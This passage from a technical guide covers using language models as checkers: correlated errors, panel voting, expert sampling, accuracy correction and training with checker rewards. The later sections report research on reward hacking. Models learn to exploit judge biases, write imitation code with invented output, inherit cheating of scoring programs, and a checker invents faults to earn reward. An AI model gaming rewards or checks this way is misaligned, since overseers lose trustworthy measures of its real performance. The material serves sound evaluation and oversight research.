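| | Different families | 0.35 | 8.9% |

Errors were less correlated across families with both probes, but shared errors fell by only 0.9 points with the mass-mean probe and didn't fall with the other. For mass-mean, in the families with more than one model, the correlation term in the formula fell from 4.9% to 3.8% of false claims, while the product of the two error rates rose from 4.9% to 5.1%. About half of the shared errors would have occurred without correlation, because both models were often wrong.

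Individual pairs differed far more, with shared-error rates from 0.5% to 29%. A user therefore learns more by testing a particular pair than by looking up who made each model. Models from different makers can also give the same wrong answers. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two models.

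These results may not carry over to expert answers. The models judged claims about topics such as simple facts, short passages and film reviews, and gave no reasoning. Gorbett and colleagues also note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's answers than when both judge claims from other sources.

Model family also seems to matter little on harder material, at least for average marks. Gonzalez and colleagues examined the university proofs in QEDBench and found that, after adjusting for the quality of each proof and the strictness of each checker, checkers changed the marks of related models by between −0.014 and +0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1. General leniency was much larger, at up to 0.36 in some subjects. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) similarly found no detectable family preference in three model families after adjusting for question difficulty and answer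 quality.

Checkers can show a small family effect and still make the same mistakes. If all seven QEDBench checkers had missed the same gap in a proof, the family effect would have been zero. The detailed rubrics may also have reduced the effect, because a checker that has the steps of a correct proof relies less on its own beliefs than one without a rubric or an answer key.

### A lower bound on shared errors without a key

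Measuring how often two checkers are wrong on the same question normally requires knowing the correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without those answers.

To test whether two checkers share errors, a user can write pairs of contradictory claims, exactly one of which must be true, and have both checkers judge each claim separately. If both checkers accept both claims in a pair, they have both accepted the false one, so the user can detect the shared error without knowing which claim is false. The share of pairs where this happens is called the consistency floor because the true shared-error rate can't be lower.

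In the paper's example, a pair consists of "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". The checkers judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim. The shared-error rate is 10%, and the floor is 6%. In the other four pairs, the checkers accept the false claim and reject the true one, which looks the same to the user as a correct verdict.

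For the octatriene, one claim could be that heating gives mainly the cis ring, and the other that it gives mainly the trans ring. Two checkers that accept anything plausible would accept both claims, which would reveal the problem. Two that confuse heat with light would both reject the cis claim and accept the trans one, leaving no contradiction to find. Writing the pairs can also take expertise, because the guarantee fails if both claims are false, for example if the compound formed some other product.

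When Gorbett and colleagues tested models' direct yes-or-no verdicts and corrected for a general tendency to answer "yes", the floor accounted for between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the set of claims. It will usually account for a smaller share when the checkers rarely contradict themselves. A high floor is a good reason to reject a pair of checkers, but a floor of zero doesn't show that they are safe. There is no useful upper limit on shared errors without the correct answers or further assumptions.

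### How many votes a panel is worth

The benefit of adding more checkers depends on how strongly their errors are correlated.

The errors of k independent checkers partly cancel when somebody averages their verdicts. If v is the variance of one checker's error, the variance of the average is v/k. If each pair of checkers has an error correlation of r, the variance of the average is instead v(1 + (k − 1)r)/k. Setting this equal to v/n, the variance for n independent checkers, gives the panel's effective number of votes:

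n = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families. Their average error correlation was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes. At the same correlation, five models would be worth 1.95 votes, and no panel, however large, could exceed 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimated that nine judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94% if their errors had been independent. On two similar sets, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. A user wouldn't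 have known in advance which model was best, so a panel still offers some protection against a poor choice.

Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they look. All nine models agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them, whereas independent judges of this quality would almost never agree on a wrong answer. More sophisticated vote weighting made up at most 11% of the shortfall, even with access to the correct answers.

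Kohli's items were everyday sentences rather than expert questions, and a third were chosen because annotators disagreed most on them. An "error" on those items may just be a minority reading. The figure of 2.18 votes therefore shouldn't be applied to a panel that checks chemistry answers. The correlation between checkers' errors might be lower there, because chemistry questions have clearer answers, or higher, because models may have the same gaps in their knowledge. With a correlation of 0.1, nine checkers would be worth five independent votes.

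### Majority or unanimity

The voting rule determines which errors a panel makes. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, had three inexpensive open models mark the 1,000 olympiad solutions that Luong and colleagues had used to test single verdicts. Each checker received a reference proof, and a solution passed if it scored at least 6 out of 7. Based on the human marks, 341 solutions should have passed. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

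| Checker or rule | Correct proofs passed (of 341) | Faulty proofs passed (of 659) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 325 | 183 | 64.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 303 | 120 | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 277 | 63 | 81.5% |
| At least two of the three | 311 | 107 | 74.4% |
| All three | 265 | 45 | 85.5% |

Requiring all three models to accept a proof gave the highest precision, while majority rule passed more of the correct proofs. Majority rule was less strict than DeepSeek alone because the two more lenient models could outvote it. Unanimity rejected 18 faulty proofs that DeepSeek alone would have passed, but it also rejected 12 correct ones.

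The table also gives a rough test of whether the three models' errors were independent. If they had been, all three models would have passed only about three of the 659 faulty proofs, but all three passed 45. Some proofs are harder to fault than others, which would produce part of this excess. Whatever the cause, the effect on the user is that about one in seven of the unanimously accepted proofs was faulty.

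Grayzel had expected unanimity to agree best with the human verdicts overall, but on 600 solutions set aside for a further test, it did no better than the other combinations. It again had higher precision than the majority vote (86% against 78%). Unanimity therefore suits someone who will build on every accepted proof, while a majority vote suits someone who mainly wants to avoid discarding good proofs. Grayzel makes no claim about checking without a reference proof, where shared errors could be more common.

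The choice of judges on a panel matters, as does the voting rule. When Pombal and colleagues combined judges from five model families by majority vote, self-preference fell but didn't disappear. Including accurate judges contributed more to the improvement than mixing families did.

### What to weigh when choosing

The most important criterion for choosing a checker is its accuracy on the checked model's own answers to similar questions. Its overall score on a public test is a poor guide to how it handles that model's mistakes. A better measure is its false acceptance rate on those answers, together with its false rejection rate. The false acceptance rate already reflects any similarity between the two models, because a checker that shares the checked model's false beliefs will accept more of its wrong answers.

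A second checker is useful when it rejects wrong answers that the first checker accepted. Among candidates that reject about the same share of wrong answers overall, the best choice is the one that rejects the most of these. It may well come from another model family, but a strong model from the first checker's family can do better than a weak one from a different family. When no such answers are available for testing, an accurate model from a different developer is a reasonable default, though the difference in developer isn't evidence that the two checkers' mistakes are independent.

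The checker least like the checked model may not be a language model. Running a program, substituting a number into an equation or looking up a measurement provides evidence that doesn't depend on a model's judgment. Even a copy of the checked model can benefit from such evidence. *VeriHarness* (2026) points out that a checker may have the same tools as the model that wrote the answer, but can use them to test one doubtful claim. A targeted calculation or search can find evidence that the original attempts missed.

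Such a check can still share the model's mistakes if the model sets it up. Some of the database queries for the solar-cell questions ran without errors but returned a mean when the question asked for a median. The set-up therefore needs its own check, preferably by someone who hasn't seen the answer.

For the octatriene, a quantum-chemical calculation can estimate the energy barrier for each way the ends could turn, and the lower barrier indicates the main product. A chemist could also heat a sample and compare the product's spectrum with those of the known cis and trans rings. The spectrum would match the cis ring even if five language models had all learned the rule for heat backwards.

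## Measuring a checker and deciding what to send to an expert

Measuring a checker's error rates requires answers already known to be correct or incorrect. If there is no answer key, experts must judge some of the answers themselves. Experts are also needed for the answers the checker can't settle, so the user has to divide the experts' time between these two tasks.

### Labelling a sample

The following procedure combines precautions from several recent studies with ordinary sampling statistics.

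1. Group the answers by checked model and type of question, because a checker's error rates can differ between groups.
2. Run the checker on all the answers, with some control answers mixed in that contain known errors. Look through the output for missing, repeated or cut-off verdicts.
3. In each group, draw a random sample of the accepted answers and another of the rejected ones.
4. Give the samples to experts without the checker's verdicts, since reviewers lean towards a verdict they can see, and without the names of the models.
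5. Get a second expert's opinion wherever the first expert and the checker disagree, and on a random share of the other answers. If only disagreements get a second look, any corrected label will move towards the checker.
6. Estimate both error rates for each group, with their margins of error.
7. Decide which verdicts to accept, which to treat as final rejections, and which to send to an expert.

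Sampling accepted and rejected answers separately makes better use of the experts. The false acceptance rate depends only on wrong answers, and a strong model gives few of them. If a model is right 90% of the time, 100 random answers will include about ten wrong ones. If the checker accepts two of those ten, its estimated false acceptance rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 56%.

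Suppose instead that a checker has accepted 690 of 1,000 answers and rejected 310, and that experts judge 100 of each. They find 9 wrong answers among the accepted ones and 77 among the rejected ones. Scaled up to all 1,000 answers, that is about 62 wrong answers accepted and 239 rejected. The checker therefore accepts about 62 of 301 wrong answers, a false acceptance rate of about 21%. The same calculation for right answers gives a false rejection rate of about 10%. Someone who will use only the accepted answers needs only the sample of those answers to estimate that about 91% of them are right.

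### Why easy control answers prove little

Control answers are cheaper than expert labels because the user writes them and knows what verdict they deserve. Salvi, Muna and Mushfique (2026), in *HandsOnAid*, used them to test four checkers: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3. The team had built a first-aid assistant that runs offline on a phone. The checkers scored seven versions of it on 41 emergency questions, from 0 to 5 points per answer. For each question, the checkers had a medically reviewed reference answer. They also had a rubric that listed twelve dangers, such as removing a tourniquet, and an answer with any of these could get at most 1 point.

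The team hid 45 controls among the real answers. Some were the reference answers themselves, some consisted only of advice to call emergency services, some sounded clear but were unhelpful, and six contained a deliberately dangerous instruction. All four checkers scored every control within the expected range and flagged all six dangerous instructions. On the real answers, any two checkers gave the same score only 53% to 64% of the time, although their scores were within one point of each other in 92% to 98% of cases. At least one checker must be wrong when two give different scores, so the checkers made frequent errors even though they passed every control.

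The safety flags varied just as much. At least one checker reported a listed danger in 80 of the 287 real answers, but all four did so in only 31.

The controls were easy because the checkers' instructions largely supplied the answers. Each checker was given the reference answer it had to recognise as excellent. The rubric stated that advice only to call emergency services could not score above 2, and the planted dangers came from the rubric's list. Real answers were seldom so clear-cut. For the best version of the assistant, 87% of the scores were 2, 3 or 4, so the checker had to decide how much a missing or vague step mattered. Six planted dangers are also too few for a precise measurement, since a checker that misses 30% of such dangers would still catch all six about one time in eight.

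Better evidence came from a medical professional, who marked 40 of the answers without knowing which version had produced them. For each of four versions, the professional's average was within about 0.3 points of the checkers'. But each average covers only ten answers, and the averages could match even if the marks on individual answers differed.

Controls are more useful when they resemble the checked model's own mistakes. For the octatriene question, an answer that gives the molecule ten carbon atoms would be a poor control. A good one would apply the rule for light to a heated molecule and get everything else right. To build such errors systematically for financial reports, *FinReasoning* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had five models write roughly 200 financial texts, and experts sorted the recurring mistakes into types. The team then planted one to three errors of those types in each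 test text without disturbing its flow, and experts verified the results. Even realistic controls can't replace a sample of real answers, because the planted errors may fall on questions that are easy for the checker. That is probably why Claude Haiku 4.5 caught planted errors more often than honest mistakes on GPQA Diamond.

A failed control is much more informative than a passed one, so controls work well for eliminating bad checkers early. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a series of such inexpensive tests to run before any expert starts work. In its example, five checkers scored an AI coach for dental hygiene students on seven measures. The screening showed that some of the coach's answers were cut off, and that one checker flagged invented facts where no other checker did. Because checkers can share a mistake, the paper also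 proposes a final stage, not yet carried out, that compares the checkers with experts who never see the checkers' scores.

Under the proposed rule, a checker passes if its agreement with the experts is not distinguishable from the experts' agreement with each other. A small sample makes passing easier because it rarely reveals a difference. A safer rule would set a maximum false acceptance rate, say 10%, and require the upper end of the margin of error around the checker's measured rate to be below it.

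### Correcting the reported accuracy

The error rates also allow a user to correct the accuracy that a checker reports, meaning the share of answers it passes. That share is the coverage, p × (1 − false rejection rate) + (1 − p) × false acceptance rate, where p is the true accuracy. Solving for p gives:

true accuracy = (reported accuracy − false acceptance rate) ÷ (1 − false rejection rate − false acceptance rate)

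Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate a disease's prevalence from the results of an imperfect test. Its denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often.

Without an answer key, Qwen3-14B passed 48.4% of the solar-cell answers that Han and colleagues collected. It accepted 45.7% of the wrong answers and rejected 41.1% of the right ones, so J is 1 − 0.411 − 0.457 = 0.132. The corrected accuracy is (0.484 − 0.457) ÷ 0.132, or about 20%, which matches the true accuracy of 20.4%.

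The match was guaranteed because the error rates came from the same answers as the reported accuracy. A real user would have to estimate the rates from a sample, and dividing by 0.132 magnifies an error in the reported accuracy 7.6 times. An error in the false acceptance rate grows less, about sixfold, because that rate also appears in the denominator. If the user estimates the false acceptance rate from 400 wrong answers, its standard error is 2.5 percentage points. An estimate 2.5 points too low gives a corrected accuracy of 33%, and one 2.5 points too high gives 2%.

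To find 400 wrong answers in this set, experts would have to label about 500 randomly chosen answers. Those labels would give a direct estimate of the accuracy, with a standard error of only 1.8 points. The user would do better to ignore the verdicts of a checker this weak.

### Error rates from another system

Reusing one set of error rates for several checked models would save a lot of expert time. It works only if the rate at which the checker rejects right answers and the rate at which it accepts wrong ones don't depend on which model wrote the answers.

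Han and colleagues' results show how badly this can fail. Without a key, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted wrong answers about four times as often from the system that could query a database as it did overall, so it put that system's accuracy at 66.4% when the true figure was 52.6%. Correcting this estimate with the checker's overall false acceptance rate of 11.1% and overall J of 0.582 gives (0.664 − 0.111) ÷ 0.582, or 95%, which is about three times as far from the truth as the uncorrected figure. The same correction gives an accuracy above 140% when Qwen3-14B checks the system that answered from memory. A user would see that 140% is impossible but could mistake 95% for a very good result.

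*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* examines the problem on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Two checkers judged answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and the table gives Youden's J for each combination.

| Subject | Checker | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
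| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both checkers were much worse at judging Gemma 3's answers. Similarity between related models can't fully explain this, since one of the checkers, Mistral Large, comes from a different developer than Gemma 3. When the study used one model's error rates to correct the scores of both, one biology comparison ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. The margin of error covered only chance variation in the samples, so labelling more answers would have narrowed it around the wrong result.

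Simulations in the same paper show that correction can make a comparison between models less accurate. The two simulated models differed in accuracy by 5 points, and the checker had a J of 0.3 on the first. When its J on the second was 0.6, correcting the comparison with the same rates for both models gave a result further from the truth than the uncorrected one.

The paper therefore recommends measuring J separately for each checked model before trusting a corrected comparison. If the margin of error for the difference in J excludes zero, the correction should not use the same checker error rates for the models. A margin that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing rates is safe, particularly if the sample is small. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes this variation in the estimate by letting the checker's error rates differ between parts of the answer set,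 but the user still needs some evidence about the rates in each part.

### How many expert labels a checker can save

Another correction, called prediction-powered inference, avoids dividing by J. It takes the share of all answers that the checker passes and adds the experts' pass rate minus the checker's on a labelled sample. If the checker passes 69% of all answers, and on 100 labelled ones it passes 68 while the experts pass 71, the estimate is 69 + 3 = 72%. A refined version gives the checker less weight when its verdicts predict the truth less well. In the simulations just described, the refined version performed better than the formula with J, but it requires labels for each model's own answers.

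How many labels this saves depends on the correlation ρ between the checker's verdicts and the truth, with both written as 0 or 1. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that adding a checker's verdicts can multiply the value of a set of expert labels by at most:

1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

The proof assumes that experts label a random sample, that verdicts are either right or wrong, and that the estimate is unbiased (correct on average). No method that meets these conditions can exceed the limit, however many verdicts the checker supplies. The last column below shows the formula's results for the solar-cell answers.

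| Checker | Youden's J | Errors in reported accuracy grow by | 100 expert labels become worth up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 with the key | 0.976 | 1.02 | well over 2,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 without it | 0.582 | 1.7 | 145 |
| Qwen3-14B without it | 0.132 | 7.6 | 101 |

The paper's best-known result applies when the checker's verdicts are right at least half of the time, but no more often than the checked model's answers are. In that case ρ² can't exceed one half, so the verdicts can at most double the value of the expert labels.

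For example, suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the checker gives 10 wrong verdicts. The checker is most informative if it catches all 10 wrong answers and its mistakes are all rejections of right ones. It then rejects 20 answers, half of which are right. In this case ρ² is 0.44, and 100 expert labels used with the checker are worth at most 180 without it. The checker is least informative if all 10 mistakes are acceptances of wrong answers. It then accepts everything and adds no information, although its verdicts are still right 90% of the time.

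A checker with a high rate of agreement can therefore still rank models incorrectly. Dorner and colleagues also show that if a checker agrees with the truth on 95% of every model's answers, its raw scores are guaranteed to rank two models correctly only if the models' true accuracies differ by more than 10 percentage points. The accuracies of leading models usually differ by much less.

In their experiments, savings were often well below the limit. On MMLU and MT-Bench, savings exceeded a factor of two only when the leading models of 2024 judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the probabilities that Llama 3.1 405B assigned to answers, rather than its yes-or-no verdicts, increased the savings. The factor remained below two for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the checker, and rose slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the checker.

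The limit is higher when checking is easier than answering. If the checker makes half as many mistakes as the checked model, the factor can reach four, and a strong checker with an answer key can far exceed that. The theorem also applies only to estimating a model's overall accuracy. A checker that saves few labels there may still be good at finding the answers that most need an expert's attention.

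### When the experts' labels are opinions

Some judgments have no right answer that an expert could derive. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, with four assigned to each proposal. At first, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, hardly more than chance.

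The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Researchers from outside a pair agreed 68% of the time with the judgments its members were strongly confident about after the discussion. The final test includes only confident judgments in which the two proposals' scores differed by at least 2 points on a five-point scale. It contains 92 pairs of proposals, and Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would match its labels 77% of the time.

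Models matched them between 41% and 60% of the time. The best, Claude Fable 5, improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, but 60% is only narrowly better than guessing on a test of this size. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 with newer models, and they scored near chance, except for GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored below it. A newer checker is not necessarily better, so each replacement needs to be measured separately.

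Baig and colleagues identified two faults that users could look for in other checkers. Swapping the order of the proposals changed some models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave proposals too much credit for closely answering the question they had been written for, despite instructions not to. Removing that question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals had been written for the same question.

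The labels are also imperfect. If two experts each choose the better proposal with probability a, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Agreement of 77% implies that a is about 0.87, so even a checker that always chose the better proposal would match one expert's labels only about 87% of the time. The researchers spent an average of six minutes on each proposal before the discussion, and a LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* doubted that either side had the resources to form a considered opinion. No one knows which proposals would have led to the best research.

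Discussion and confidence ratings are worth copying when experts label technical answers. Dropping the disputed cases is riskier because they are probably hard for the checker too, so its error rates will look too low without them. The user can keep the disputed cases as a separate group and send similar answers to more than one expert.

### Escalating by confidence

A user can measure a checker's confidence in each verdict and send the doubtful cases to an expert. The measure can be a probability that the checker outputs, or the share of repeated runs that give the same verdict. Dorner and colleagues cite Jung and colleagues for a related proposal, in which the judge abstains when its confidence is too low.

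Neither number can be trusted without checking. For example, gpt-oss-20B dismissed a correct criticism of a program with 99% confidence. To check the numbers, the user sorts the accepted answers in the labelled sample by confidence and looks for a threshold above which few are wrong. The user should then test that threshold on a second sample, because the one that looks best in the first sample does so partly by luck.

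The second sample may have to be large. If 3% of the answers above the threshold were wrong, a random sample of 100 would contain no errors only about 5% of the time. An expert who finds no errors in 100 answers can therefore be fairly sure that the error rate is below 3%. Being as sure that it is below 1% takes about 300 answers without an error. If 3 of the 100 are wrong, the true rate could be as high as 8%.

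Dorner and colleagues point out that a checker's abstentions can distort comparisons between models. If the checker is confident mainly about easy questions and the user counts only its confident verdicts, a model that does well on easy questions and badly on the rest will look better than it is. The score should therefore include the experts' decisions on the answers sent to them.

The checker's confidence also doesn't help with types of question on which it did poorly in the earlier measurements. If J is close to zero for a type, or nobody has labelled a sample of it, all answers of that type should go to an expert.

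### A budget for expert time

Suppose an expert needs half an hour for each of the 1,000 answers in the sampling example, or 500 hours in total. The table shows how the checker's mistakes might be distributed. In practice, the user would have to estimate these counts from a first labelled sample.

| Checker's verdict | Answers | Checker's mistakes | Hours to review all | Hours per mistake found |
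|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, high confidence | 500 | 15 wrong answers | 250 | 16.7 |
| Accepted, low confidence | 190 | 45 wrong answers | 95 | 2.1 |
| Rejected | 310 | 70 right answers | 155 | 2.2 |

With 160 hours, experts can review 320 answers. A sensible plan is to review all 190 low-confidence acceptances, 100 randomly chosen high-confidence acceptances, and 30 randomly chosen rejections.

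Experts find 45 wrong answers in the first group and about 3 in the second. Removing them leaves about 642 accepted answers, 12 of them wrong, so precision rises from 91% to 98%. Reviewing 320 randomly chosen accepted answers instead would raise it to only 95%. Reviewing the 100 high-confidence answers uncovers few mistakes, but it is the only way to learn whether the unreviewed answers are as reliable as the checker's confidence suggests.

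Experts make mistakes too. An expert who wrongly rejects 5% of right answers would reject about 5 of the 97 right answers in the high-confidence sample, which contains only 3 wrong ones. The user therefore needs second opinions on the roughly 55 answers where the expert and the checker disagree, which takes about 28 hours. Rechecking a tenth of the other reviewed answers takes another 13 hours, bringing the total to about 200.

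The 30 rejections should include about 7 right answers, which suggests that the checker has rejected roughly 70 right answers in all. Finding the rest would take another 140 hours, or just over two hours for each right answer. That could be worthwhile if the answers are candidate solutions to an open problem, but not if the checked model can produce another answer in a minute.

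## Using a checker's verdicts to train a model

When a model takes only a minute to produce each answer, a user can ask for many and use the checker to choose among them. Developers also use a checker's verdicts to train the model, either by keeping the accepted answers as training examples or by turning each verdict into a reward. All of these uses favour answers that the checker rates highly, including wrong ones that it overrates.

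*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) breaks a judge's score into the answer's true quality, the judge's biases and random noise. Systematic mistakes do more harm than random ones, because a model in training can learn to produce whatever the judge is biased towards. Nothing about an answer predicts the noise, so the model can't learn to exploit it.

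### Picking the best of many attempts

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem and all are wrong. If the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers, and its mistakes are independent, it rejects all 16 with probability 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%, so it accepts at least one 81% of the time. Extra attempts help on problems the model can sometimes solve, but on the others they only make the checker more likely to accept a wrong answer. A second, independent review of each accepted attempt would cut the 81% to 15%, because a wrong attempt would pass both reviews only 1% of the time.

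If the checker catches every error except one kind, such as applying the rule for light to a heated molecule, a second review doesn't help, because the checker accepts that error every time. If each of 16 attempts has an independent 10% chance of containing the error, the chance of accepting at least one wrong answer is 81%, with or without a second review. If the model instead makes the error in all 16 attempts at one problem in ten, and never elsewhere, that chance falls to 10%. But on those problems the checker accepts all 16 wrong answers, which a user could easily take as strong evidence that they are right.

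Many checkers give a score instead of a yes or no, and the user keeps the attempt with the highest score. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, calculate how much an imperfect checker gains this way. Let G be an attempt's true quality and P the checker's score, both measured in standard deviations from their averages, with a correlation of ρ between them. If the two follow a joint normal distribution, then

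G = ρP + a remainder unrelated to P

Picking the highest score selects for a high P. It has no effect on the remainder, which averages zero. For N attempts, this gives:

expected quality of the chosen attempt = ρ × expected highest score among N attempts

A perfect checker's scores have a correlation of 1 with true quality, so a checker with a correlation of 0.5 provides half the gain. The highest of 16 scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing the highest-scoring attempt therefore improves quality by an average of 1.77 standard deviations with the perfect checker and 0.88 with the weaker one. The weaker checker would need nearly 3,000 attempts to match the perfect checker's gain from 16.

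This result assumes that the attempts are independent draws from a fixed model, and that the remainder is unrelated to the score even among the top-scoring attempts. Real checkers often break the second assumption, because the top of the ranking fills up with answers they overrate. In one of Reddy and Karmakar's tests, on small computer-generated programs, a scorer with a correlation of about 0.5 chose among 4,096 candidates, and its choices earned only about 32% as much as a perfect checker's.

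Language models did better on ordinary programming problems. When Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between two attempts, its choices achieved 84% of the best available result, and this fell to 73% when it chose among 32. For the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figure fell from 86% to 82%, which could be due to chance.

The formula is even more optimistic for training. It allows for slow progress but not for decline, because its remainder averages zero. But training changes the model that writes the attempts, and can push it towards low-quality answers that score highly.

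### Filtering training data

In filtering, the developer collects attempts at thousands of problems, keeps some that the checker accepts, and trains the model to imitate them. If the checker wrongly accepts an attempt, the model may learn to imitate its errors.

Extra attempts can make the training examples worse. Suppose a model gets half of its attempts right on 700 of 1,000 problems and none right on the other 300. The checker accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and each verdict is independent of the others.

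| Filtering rule | Solutions kept | Wrong ones among them |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt per problem, kept if accepted | 380 | 65 (17%) |
| 16 attempts, keep one accepted attempt per problem | 944 | 314 (33%) |
| 16 attempts, keep one only if at least five are accepted | 678 | 72 (11%) |

Under the second rule, 244 of the 300 problems that the model can't solve contribute a wrong solution. The third rule excludes nearly all of these problems, because the checker accepts only one or two of the 16 attempts at a typical one. It would not exclude an error that the model always makes and the checker always misses.

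A few bad examples may matter if they share a pattern. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty checkers in training. In one study, researchers trained six models on worked examples, 1.2% of which cheated the program that scored them. Two of the six models began to cheat within 100 steps of later training, and their true performance collapsed. Keeping only the examples that truly succeeded removed the inherited cheating. But two of eight models trained without any cheating examples also learned to cheat, so the examples may have affected how badly models failed more than how often.

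### Turning verdicts into rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model typically makes a group of attempts at each problem, and the checker gives each attempt a reward, such as 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection. Training then makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored above the group's average. This repeats for hundreds of steps, so the model gradually adapts to the checker. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for cases where a model earns more reward without doing the task better.

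Random mistakes by the checker do limited damage. On average, a right attempt earns more reward than a wrong one by an amount equal to Youden's J. As long as J is positive, the reward still pushes the model toward right answers, only more weakly. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, leaving a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5% to 72% on a set of competition problems, compared with 76% under correct rewards. Llama 3.1 8B, however, collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

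A checker with a good J overall can have a negative J on a particular kind of question. Suppose a model answers the octatriene question eight times, giving "cis" in four attempts and "trans" in four. If the checker has the rule for heat backwards, it rewards only the wrong "trans" attempts. Training then makes "trans" more likely, probably on similar questions too, and further training strengthens the mistake.

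Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested such patterns in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by adding flaws to a perfect checker for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The model trained with the unaltered checker reached about 86% accuracy.

| Planted flaw | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Slower learning, usually with a similar final result |
| Rejects right answers written in English | Slower learning, as models found ways around the rule |
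| Accepts near misses | Progress stops early |
| Accepts any answer containing a certain polite opening word | Progress stops at about 64% |
| Accepts any answer that names a certain programming language | Accuracy falls below 1% |

The last two flaws are similar, but the models behaved differently with each. Models that learned to use the polite word still did the arithmetic properly, while those that learned to name the programming language also wrote imitation code with invented output. The reward reinforced the code and output along with the name.

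The false acceptance rate before training did not predict the outcome. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer did more harm than accepting them on both sides, even though it produced fewer false acceptances at the start. Using the perfect checker at every tenth step mostly repaired the cases where progress had stopped, but preventing collapse required using it at every second step.

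False acceptances generally do more harm than false rejections. Elasky and colleagues point out in their debate study that a false acceptance trains the model to treat flawed reasoning as acceptable, while a false rejection only withholds a reward. In a programming study that Gupta and Joshi cite, two faulty checkers had the same J of 0.3. The model scored 14.6 when trained with the checker whose mistakes were mostly false acceptances, 16.0 with the one whose mistakes were mostly false rejections, and 20.8 with a checker that made no mistakes.

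Reddy and Karmakar also ran a small training experiment, in which Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote programs for 400 steps. A simple statistical scorer rewarded it based on surface features of the code. In two runs, the researchers updated the scorer every 25 steps using fresh labels for 10% of the recent attempts.

| Source of the reward | Final reward | Final score on real tests |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer, never updated | 0.615 | 0.063 |
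| Scorer, updated with a language model's verdicts | 0.530 | 0.288 |
| Scorer, updated with real test results | 0.528 | 0.397 |
| Real tests | 0.460 | 0.460 |

The run with the highest reward produced by far the worst programs, although its score on the real tests had reached 0.617 before collapsing. Each figure comes from a single run, and a scorer this crude is easier to exploit than a good language model. Still, the comparison suggests that developers should keep correcting the checker during training, preferably with evidence that doesn't come from a model.

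### Training for a weaker judge

In two 2024 studies, training against a judge had different effects on how easily people could check a model's answers. Kirchner and colleagues trained a model and a weaker checker against each other, so that the model learned to write solutions the checker could assess. The solutions also became easier for people to check. Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval, and the models' wrong answers became harder for people to spot.

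A solution can be easy to follow and still be wrong, and Elasky and colleagues note that Kirchner's method aims at clear reasoning, not true conclusions. For the octatriene question, training with Kirchner's method might produce an answer that sets out each step for a checker to test, while training on approval alone might produce a smoother paragraph with the same faulty step.

### A proof checker that is itself checked

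The Chinese company DeepSeek used a trained checker as the reward for writing proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe the process:

1. Experts scored model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed).
2. The team trained a checker to list a proof's faults and predict the experts' score, without a reference solution. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between the two scores.
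3. That reward left a loophole, because the checker could give a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults. Experts therefore marked the checker's reports too, and the team trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported faults were real. The first checker's reward was then multiplied by the meta-verifier's mark.
4. The team trained a model to write proofs and assess them. The proof's score made up 76% of the reward and the quality of the self-assessment 24%.
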